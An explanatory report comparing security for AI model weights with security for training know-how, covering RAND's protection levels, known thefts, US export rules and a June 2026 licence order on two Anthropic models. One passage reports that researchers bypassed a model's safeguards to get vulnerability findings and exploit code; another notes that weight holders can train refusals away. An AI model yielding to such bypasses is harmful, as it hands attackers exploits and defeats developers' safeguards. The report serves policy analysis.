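# Controlling AI model weights versus controlling the know-how to retrain them

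## What are weights and know-how, and why does the difference matter?

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so governments and AI companies try to restrict access to the weights of the most capable models. But another developer can reach the same capability without the file by training its own model. This requires computing power, or compute, which mainly comes from specialised chips. It also requires know-how, which covers everything else that goes into training a comparable model: methods, code, prepared data and staff skill. Restricting access to the weights does not directly stop know-how from spreading, so how much it achieves is an open question.

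A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is usually called a "weight", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Software sets the weights automatically during training. It feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of examples, the weights encode the model's abilities in a form that engineers still understand poorly.

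### How a developer makes a model

The work starts with data. The Reflection Team began with 245 billion raw web pages for its model Beam, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Deciding what to keep was harder, because the standard quality filters for web text would have thrown out 80 to 88 per cent of the mathematics, code and science text from the web that the team ended up using. The team therefore sorted pages by subject and filtered each subject by its own rules. With material from other sources, the finished collection came to about 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words).

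Next the developer chooses its methods, and it cannot afford to try them all at full size. Reflection used a "scaling ladder", a series of test models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active weights (those at work on any one token), against 23 billion in the finished model. The team trained a baseline recipe at each size and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute spent and L is the model's error on text held back for testing. The constant b is negative, so error falls towards a floor of c as compute rises. To value a proposed change, the team trained a test model with it, noted the error, and used the curve to work out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error. If the new recipe used 100 units and the old one would have needed 110, the change is worth 10 per cent. Reflection treated anything under 5 per cent as noise, and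 it tested changes to the data mixture the same way as changes to the network's design.

The final training run, which produces the released model, starts only after this. Its main part is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Reflection did this in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is poor at following instructions.

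Further training, or post-training, shapes its behaviour. Engineers train the base model on worked examples of good answers. They also let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning. Beam made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks on about 10,500 chips, more chips than pre-training had used. All of this training alters the same set of numbers, and people call the resulting file the model's weights.

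### What the file gives its holder

Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US Senate committee in April that the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. Published files are somewhat smaller. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has weights of about 1,560 gigabytes, according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), a simulation study of the hardware such models need. Those weights would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte portable drive.

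Spread evenly over 32 specialised chips, Kimi K3's weights fill almost 49 gigabytes of memory on each chip before the model processes any input. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips. Commey (2026) therefore remarks in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that, for anyone without that equipment, being able to download the weights is still far from being able to use them.

Most people who use a leading model never have its weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and sends back only its answers. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it or shut it off. They can also train it further, including to remove the refusals added in post-training.

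Some developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of how scientists use such models, notes that the term does not imply that the training data or code are public. They usually are not. A restricted model is one whose weights or use the developer or the law denies to some people.

One exception, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), shows how much the weights file leaves out. It published six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence along with nearly everything that went into making them. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes. The training data take up 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times as much, and the release also includes 17 collections of code and the logs of 58 training runs. Someone with only the weights could run and modify the model but would have a poor idea of how to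 make its successor. However, an expert who studies a set of weights can recover some of the design choices behind it.

### What know-how consists of

Know-how comes in three forms, and they travel in different ways.

Written methods and code are the easiest kind of know-how to picture. Reflection's report includes a short table of settings for its pre-training run, including the learning rate, which governs how far each adjustment moves the weights. The rate climbs over the first 3,547 steps to a peak of about 0.00076, then declines to a thousandth of that. Anyone can copy this in a line of text, but the team needed extensive trials on small models to find the right peak. Much valuable knowledge about training is likewise slow to discover but quick to pass on. This includes knowledge of what fails, such as Reflection's finding that you learn very little from test models with fewer than half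 a billion active weights.

The research organisation RAND uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and that some of the most important could be shared in a casual conversation. RAND therefore grades the protection of insights on a five-level scale separate from the one it uses for weights. Toner similarly writes that what she calls algorithmic secrets may be only a sentence long, and that researchers often carry them in their heads from one company to another when they change jobs.

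Prepared data is bulkier. Web text is only part of it, and developers now buy much of the rest. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes American firms that recruit thousands of specialists to write demonstrations of expert work, and that build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise real jobs. A departing employee cannot memorise a collection like that, but anyone who receives a copy does not have to commission the work again.

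The third form is tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, so people pass it on by working together. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase for it, "we can know more than we can tell."

Handling a training run that goes wrong is a plausible example of know-how. Now and then the model's error jumps without much warning. The engineers can wait for it to settle, or they can return to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. In the first phase of training its largest model, the K2 Team counted 267 such episodes and went back a significant distance 29 times. It also wrote and published a program that automates part of this decision. But the program's alarm levels fit the range of errors in that run, and nothing in it prevents the run from repeatedly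 returning to the same saved copy. A team that borrows the program must still choose new levels and notice when these returns repeat. People who have been through several such runs presumably do this better than people who have read about them, though we can't tell from K2's logs how much better.

Some tacit knowledge can become written knowledge. Engineers turn their judgement into code when they can, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* argues that language models can now put some of it into words by studying what experts do.

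Export control specialists call it intangible technology transfer when controlled software or knowledge crosses a border electronically, in speech or through teaching, without a physical shipment. Both weights and know-how can travel this way, but export rules treat them differently. The practical difference is size. A security team can hope to notice several terabytes of weights leaving a company's network, but not know-how shared in a sentence over dinner.

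### The argument against guarding the file

These facts suggest a simple argument:

1. Anyone with the know-how and enough compute can rebuild a capability.
2. Know-how travels.
3. So guarding the weights only delays the capability's spread.

*Model Panic*, a paper from the think tank R Street, which defends open-weight models, raises the same problem by asking whether closing off one provider controls the capability or merely determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

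The argument has a gap because "know-how" changes meaning between the first two lines. Rebuilding a model takes the whole set of methods, data and skill, but usually only part of this leaks, such as one technique, one employee's experience or one stolen dataset. Whether that part is enough depends on what the recipient already has. A strong laboratory may lack only a single idea, while a weak one could receive a complete set of documents and still fail because it has no people who have done the work before. The argument therefore needs a premise about how much of what a particular recipient lacks is covered by the leaked know-how.

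It also assumes that the recipient has compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. Retraining a model takes far more hardware than running a copy. Moonshot recommends 64 chips to run Kimi K3, whereas Reflection used 6,144 for weeks on pre-training alone. The models and equipment differ, so the hundredfold gap is only a rough indication, but a gap of anything like that size means that many people could run a stolen model but not train a replacement.

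Commey's model shows how these two premises affect the length of the delay. It gives a yearly rate to each route to a capability, such as theft, independent development, or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If the routes are independent and the rates constant, the average wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a rate of 0.5 for stealing the weights and 0.5 for rebuilding the model. Its average wait is one year. Perfect security for the weights removes the first rate and lengthens the wait to two years. If the group is short of chips and its rate for rebuilding is only 0.1, the same security lengthens the wait from 20 months to ten years. Security "only delays" the group in both cases, but it adds one year in the first and more than eight in the second.

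According to Commey, whether a delay is worth anything depends on who has to wait. Withholding a model holds back those who have no other route to a comparable capability. A state agency may have several routes and a hospital's security staff none, in which case restriction can set back defenders more than the attackers it is aimed at. It can also keep the model from petty criminals who would never have managed to steal or build one. The value of the delay also depends on how the time is used. If software maintainers spend an extra year fixing flaws that the model can find, the delay improves security even though attackers eventually get the model.

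## What does a thief gain from each, and how hard is each to guard?

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once. A thief who steals a training method still needs the chips and engineers to train a model, but can then use the method on every later model too. Methods are harder to guard because a company's researchers have to know them to do their jobs, whereas the weights can be kept on a few servers.

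### What stolen weights are worth

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND studied how to protect weights, said that a thief who steals them avoids a training bill of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model is cheap by comparison, and Nevo put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024.

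*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things that a thief with the weights still needs: compute to run the model, and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights file. Nevo considers both needs minor. That seems right for a state or a large company, but a small group would have to buy or rent something like the 64 specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3.

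According to Nevo, whether a stolen model loses its value when the next generation comes out depends on what the thief wants. For a country trying to keep up economically, the advantage would fade, although the theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worries more about someone using a model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that today can still help after its developer releases a better one, unless defenders have found a way to prevent the harm by then.

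### What a stolen method is worth

To illustrate how valuable a method can be, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences guide its further training. A thief who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made every language model they trained far more useful, and the advantage would have grown with each generation of models.

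Such an advantage can be roughly measured in months of progress. The RAND report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of about 2.8 each year. At that rate, an insight that halves the compute a model needs is worth about eight months of the field's average progress, and one that cuts it tenfold is worth about 27 months. The pace may have changed since 2023, so these figures are only a guide.

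A stolen method is more useful to a thief who has more chips. If it halves the compute each model needs, a company with 10,000 chips gains as much as it would from acquiring another 10,000, but a thief with no chips gains nothing. Techniques that need little compute are a partial exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for improving a model after pre-training, or for getting better answers out of it while it runs, because a small team could apply them to an open-weight model without training one of its own.

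### Which to guard first

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that certain insights are in some respects worth more than any single model, because an insight can improve many generations of models. But Toner told the Senate committee that AI companies' highest priority is generally thought to be protecting the weights of their leading models.

These views can be reconciled because the RAND team is describing the value of an insight to a rival that can train its own models. Few rivals can do that, while many more thieves could use the weights. Guarding the weights also helps protect the methods, since an expert can recover some design choices from the file. RAND therefore designed its protections for insights as additions to its protections for weights. Even so, the team accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 on RAND's five-level scale and its insights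 only to level 2, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the opposite order in the essay series Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect both but thought methods more urgent, mainly because of timing. He argued that the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would not help China much without the methods behind them, and that the weights that would really matter were those of a future system able to do AI research. Companies were already developing the ideas for such a system, so in his view those ideas needed protection years before the weights did.

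Aschenbrenner also argued that if methods improve about threefold a year, a company that keeps two years' worth of them secret has an advantage equivalent to ten times the compute. He estimated that US restrictions on chip exports raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a single year's worth of leaked methods could offset that increase.

The essays predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but public evidence can't settle whether the prediction came true, because this kind of leak leaves few traces. The essays also assumed that American companies would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. The Chinese company DeepSeek made that assumption look weaker. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using roughly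 a tenth of the compute, partly because of new methods. Toner warns against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft. If a rival can invent its own methods, guarding a secret only delays the rival until it finds the same method itself.

### What makes an insight hard to keep secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to judge how hard an insight is to protect:

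- **Size:** how much information it contains, and so how easily one person could remember it or pass it on.
- **Access:** how many people need it for their work.
- **Medium:** where it exists, whether in code, in documents, in the weights or only in people's heads.
- **Observability:** how much outsiders can learn about it from the finished product.

Two more properties affect what an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how well it works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it.

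The attention mechanism is a good test of these properties. It is the core of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies most of today's language models. It determines how much each token in a passage draws on every other token:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of each key, stops them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares.

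Google would probably have struggled to keep this secret if it had tried. The idea fits on one line, and participants in RAND's workshop thought an insight this compact could leak through an overheard phone call. Every engineer who built the network or made it run faster would have needed to know it. It would have existed in code, design documents and people's memories, and the structure of any weights file would have given clues to it. Google's only advantage would have been that outsiders probably could not have worked out the formula from the model's answers and speed, although these can reveal parts of a model's design.

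A thief would have had good reason to want the transformer design before Google published it in 2017. Engineers have since used attention for images, sound and protein structures as well as text, and versions of it are still in use nine years later. It is less clear how long Google could have kept the design to itself. Some translation systems already used a simpler form of attention by 2015, so another team might well have developed the transformer within a few years.

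Some insights are easier to protect. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise, and a company can protect it much as it protects weights. But RAND found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

### Servers and people

RAND's two reports use the same basic method, so they allow a fairly direct comparison. For the 2024 report on weights, Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, 18 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. For the report on insights, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and a workshop held in May 2025. They listed 44 ways someone might steal insights, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones that exist mainly because people can communicate insights to each other.

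An increase from 38 to 44 understates the difference. Someone who overhears a conversation at an AI company is still a long way from having its weights, but may already have learned the method. Many routes that were only a first step towards stealing weights are therefore enough on their own to steal a method. The experts also judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about people, particularly employees who accidentally give something away.

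Weights are easier to confine than know-how. By level 2 of RAND's security scale for weights, a company keeps them only on servers and never on laptops. This is practical because hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. According to RAND's 2024 report, most employees who work with a model can use it through an interface, without copying it. Researchers and engineers, however, need the details of the architecture and can carry them in their heads. Weights are harder to guard in one respect, because customers expect a commercial model to be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold it.

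A calculation that Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. With only five such employees, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

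A company can reduce the number of people with access to its weights without stopping anyone's work. For a method, the number depends on how many people need it to do their jobs. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. If 1,000 people know a secret, the company has to be 99.9 per cent sure of each person to have the same chance of keeping it as with 50 people and 98 per cent certainty about each. The figures in this calculation are invented and people's decisions are not fully independent, but it explains why so much of RAND's advice on insights is about limiting who knows what.

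### What the five levels ask of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for insights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should usually stop | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Secure logins and other routine precautions |
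| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Security training, sharing only with teams that need to know, formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a dishonest employee | Background screening, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that could expose them to pressure, review of publications and social media posts, searches on leaving secure areas |
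| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's resources | Security clearance, no remote work on insights, tighter travel limits, possibly housing on site |

The first two levels are ordinary good practice. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors already do. At level 4, the company starts to intrude on employees' private lives. It also requires them to take holidays, partly so that a colleague covering for them might notice something wrong. At level 5, staff may discuss the protected insights only in approved places. Only people cleared under a single country's system may have access, and they may not routinely share the insights with foreign nationals. Even then, the RAND team claims only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

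The higher levels depend on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge into separate groups and controlling what passes between them. The RAND team illustrates this with an imaginary company in which one team has found a training recipe that uses much less compute than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on another team, has to decide which data to prepare next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

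If a researcher asks about the recipe at a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2 the recipe team's leader gives her a summary instead, because she doesn't need the rest. At level 3 each team's work has a codename, a researcher with access to the recipe writes her a summary that leaves out its techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4 two people must approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden mark so that the company can trace a leak. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and someone hands it to her in person at a designated place.

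By then, a thief who took everything on Dr Chen's computer would learn little about the recipe. But if the summary raised another question, Dr Chen would presumably have to repeat the whole process. The RAND team acknowledges that this separation is a poor fit for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Compartments also work better for some insights than for others. A company can divide a long recipe among several teams, so that no one person could leak all of it. But it can't usefully divide a formula as short as the one for attention, and can only reduce the number of people who know it.

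The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the highest levels of security justified the damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture. People from the intelligence world mostly thought measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money. Only one of the 20 participants was there as an expert in AI research, so the workshop is better evidence about the threat than about how much research a company would lose.

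Aschenbrenner thought strict security was clearly worth slower research. He argued that a company that slows its research by 10 per cent may fall behind its competitors, but the United States is better off keeping 90 per cent of its progress than letting a rival take all of it. This comparison assumes that strict security would stop every leak and that a rival would otherwise get everything.

The case for security level 4 or 5 depends heavily on how much it would slow an AI company's research, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose the progress a company keeps from a rival equals the speed of its research multiplied by the share of its advances that stays secret. If half of those advances would leak without the extra security, measures that slow research by 10 per cent leave the company better off once they bring the leaked share below about 44 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly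 0.5. If the measures halved the speed of research, the company would need perfect secrecy just to break even.

Companies have not yet reached these levels even for weights, which are easier to protect than the know-how. RAND's scale for weights uses the same five classes of attacker. In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same reviews as placing both below it. Either way, the companies may be able to keep out criminal gangs but cannot count on keeping out a capable state.

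### What thieves have taken so far

Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described three thefts to the Senate committee. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking large amounts of confidential information while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Much of it concerned Google's own AI chips, so it was more about making compute than training models. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thought much of the data could probably help train advanced models.

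The Mercor theft shows the risk of relying too much on the size of the weights to protect them. The hackers took four terabytes, which is about as large as Toner believes a leading model's weights to be. A large file is easier to protect only if the company limits how fast data can leave and someone is watching. Mercor was also a supplier, so its customers could not have prevented the theft by securing their own servers. Nevo's team had similarly concluded in 2024 that training data was harder to protect than weights because developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from other companies.

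As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. RAND's 2024 report does, however, count one leading model, or arguably two, that leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press coverage of a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

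This record is too incomplete to show that weights are already safer than know-how. Many of the national security experts whom Nevo's team interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Leaks of know-how must be undercounted too, since a researcher who says too much at a conference may never realise it.

### What laboratories keep to themselves

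Companies can also slow the spread of a method by not publishing it. Both insights discussed above, attention and reinforcement learning from human feedback, reached rivals through published papers. According to Situational Awareness, developers published almost everything until about 2022, but by 2024 the leading ones had stopped publishing their advances. Aschenbrenner expected this to open a wide gap between the leading companies and everyone who relied on public research.

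If a few companies stay silent, they protect only the methods that nobody else discovers and publishes. Other developers still publish a lot. Reflection did so with Beam, and the K2 Team published almost everything behind its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, and note that publication can advance science and lead to beneficial uses. At their level 4, however, companies would review papers, blog posts and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work.

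Aschenbrenner cites trading firms as evidence that businesses can keep even short secrets. People in the industry had said that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms kept making money. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal, and it concerns firms that succeeded. Firms whose secrets got out would be less likely to come up as examples.

Toner separates secrecy about methods from secrecy about risks. A government needs to know what a company's models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, why the company believes its safety measures are good enough, and how much it already uses AI to do its own research. Very little of this would help a competitor train a better model. A company can therefore keep its training methods secret and still tell the government how dangerous its models are.

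## Does the law restrict the file, the knowledge or both?

Export law can restrict both the weights and the know-how, but so far it has mostly left the know-how unrestricted. The United States restricts the chips developers need to train models. It also wrote a rule on weights but never enforced it, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. None of these measures required a licence to explain how to train a language model. In October 2026 China proposed a list of controls that seems to cover more of the know-how.

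### What counts as technology

About 40 states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Each state writes the lists into its own law. An entry identifies an item by its technical specifications, and related entries cover the software and technology for that item. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has analysed how these rules apply to AI.

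The Arrangement defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This can be technical data, such as plans, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes training people and passing on working knowledge. Under this definition alone, a government could control every form of know-how, even tacit knowledge.

States control technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that put the item on the list. Suppose a government lists systems that recognise submarines from sonar recordings with more than a certain accuracy. Engineers who build such a system probably use the attention mechanism, but so do people who build translation software, so attention does not set the system apart. According to SIPRI, basic machine-learning algorithms would usually not count as "required" for this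 reason, even when the finished model is controlled.

Training data is more likely to pass. The more developers select and label data for a particular purpose, the easier it is to argue that a controlled system requires it. The labelled sonar recordings in this example might well qualify. Many arms manufacturers prepare or commission their own data, which makes the decision easier.

A general-purpose language model is a much harder case because its developer did not design it for any listed item. To control the know-how behind it, a government would probably have to list the model or its weights, then add an entry for the technology required to develop them. Even then, a training method that works equally well on smaller, unlisted models might not count as "required".

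States also generally exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research from these controls. A government can therefore control a training method only until someone publishes it, whether that is its owner or someone who discovers it independently. Because the leading companies stopped publishing their advances, governments could in principle control more of those companies' know-how.

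States can also use "catch-all" controls to restrict transfers of unlisted technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for the missiles that deliver them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. An engineer who taught ordinary training methods to a missile programme could break the law, even though the same lesson would be legal in a university. SIPRI notes that authorities can't see intangible transfers as they can shipments, so they rely on audits and digital forensics to detect violations. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

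### When an explanation is an export

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main rules on civilian technology with military uses. Under their deemed-export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

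If an Indian engineer works in California on a temporary visa and an American colleague explains a controlled manufacturing process to her at a whiteboard, their employer may need the same licence as if it had emailed the instructions to India. The employer would not need that licence if she were a permanent resident of the United States.

The deemed-export rule has no list of technologies of its own and applies only to technology that another rule already controls. If a way of training language models is not on the control list, an American researcher can normally explain it to a foreign colleague without a licence.

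The rule fits weights better than it fits most AI know-how. According to the Harvard Law Review, an employee who gets direct access to a model's weights has probably received a release of technology. Ordinary users are in a different position because they never see the weights, architecture or source code.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the first US export controls on the weights of general AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the entry covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting both pre-training and later training. That much training would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

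Sending such weights to any other country would have required a licence. BIS would normally have approved applications for companies based in 17 partner countries and territories, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refused those for companies based elsewhere. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced with certain chips under US jurisdiction.

Entry 4E091 covered the file. It defined parameters as the values a model learns during training, which leaves out the code, data and methods that produce them. The drafters also exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or the listed partners. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore have worked with its weights without a licence, and 4E091 did not restrict what she learned about training them.

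Open-weight models were exempt too, because the regulations don't apply to published technology. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could therefore have avoided the requirement by publishing them. Open-weight releases also raised the threshold for closed models. If the largest open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence.

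The rule tried to slow retraining by restricting compute. *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, as reproduced in the eCFR, required buyers who received chips under the exception to promise not to rent them to companies based outside the listed countries for training 4E091-class models. The drafters seem to have assumed that a rival with the know-how would still need American chips.

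Better know-how would also have weakened the threshold over time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept halving every eight months, the rate RAND cites, then by December 2026 a developer would need only about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold, to match a model that took 10^26 in January 2025. The rule would still have covered the old model's weights, but not the weights of an equally capable new one.

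These controls never took practical effect, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect a year later. The GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

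The federal code still mentioned 4E091 in August 2026. The government has five years to bring a case, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule even though nobody was enforcing it.

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article in an investment newsletter, reported on December 2 that BIS had formally repealed the rule. The repeal was probably part of a regulation on chips that took effect on November 19, since both contain an exemption for American companies in five countries. A complete repeal would also remove 4E091, leaving the US control list with no entry for the weights of general-purpose models.

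### Eighteen days in June

The Trump administration had meanwhile used export controls on AI models in a different way. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

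On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

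Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

In a second letter two weeks later, dated June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees as well as Anthropic's own, but did not deal with Fable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Mythos remained limited to selected organisations.

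Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says two things had changed. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and it had promised the government early access to future models. Anthropic also questioned how much danger there had been. In its tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot in China, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could already do with a Chinese model.

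The order also did little about know-how. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick aimed it at the two models themselves. A foreign engineer who had helped train Mythos lost permission to use it for two weeks, but the letter doesn't seem to have required a licence for her to discuss how she had trained it. Nearly everyone who lost access had only ever queried a hosted model, so weights were not the main target either.

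### Is using a model an export?

Many of the legal objections concerned this kind of remote use. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on the BIS website at the end of June.

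Harvard Law Review compares the models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code. Someone who uses Fable receives even less than object code, because the program stays on Anthropic's machines.

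Commerce might reply that access to Fable does pass on some of its capability, because a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that if sharing object code isn't a controlled release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code, then giving access to a model shouldn't be one just because someone could distill it. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, but the comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

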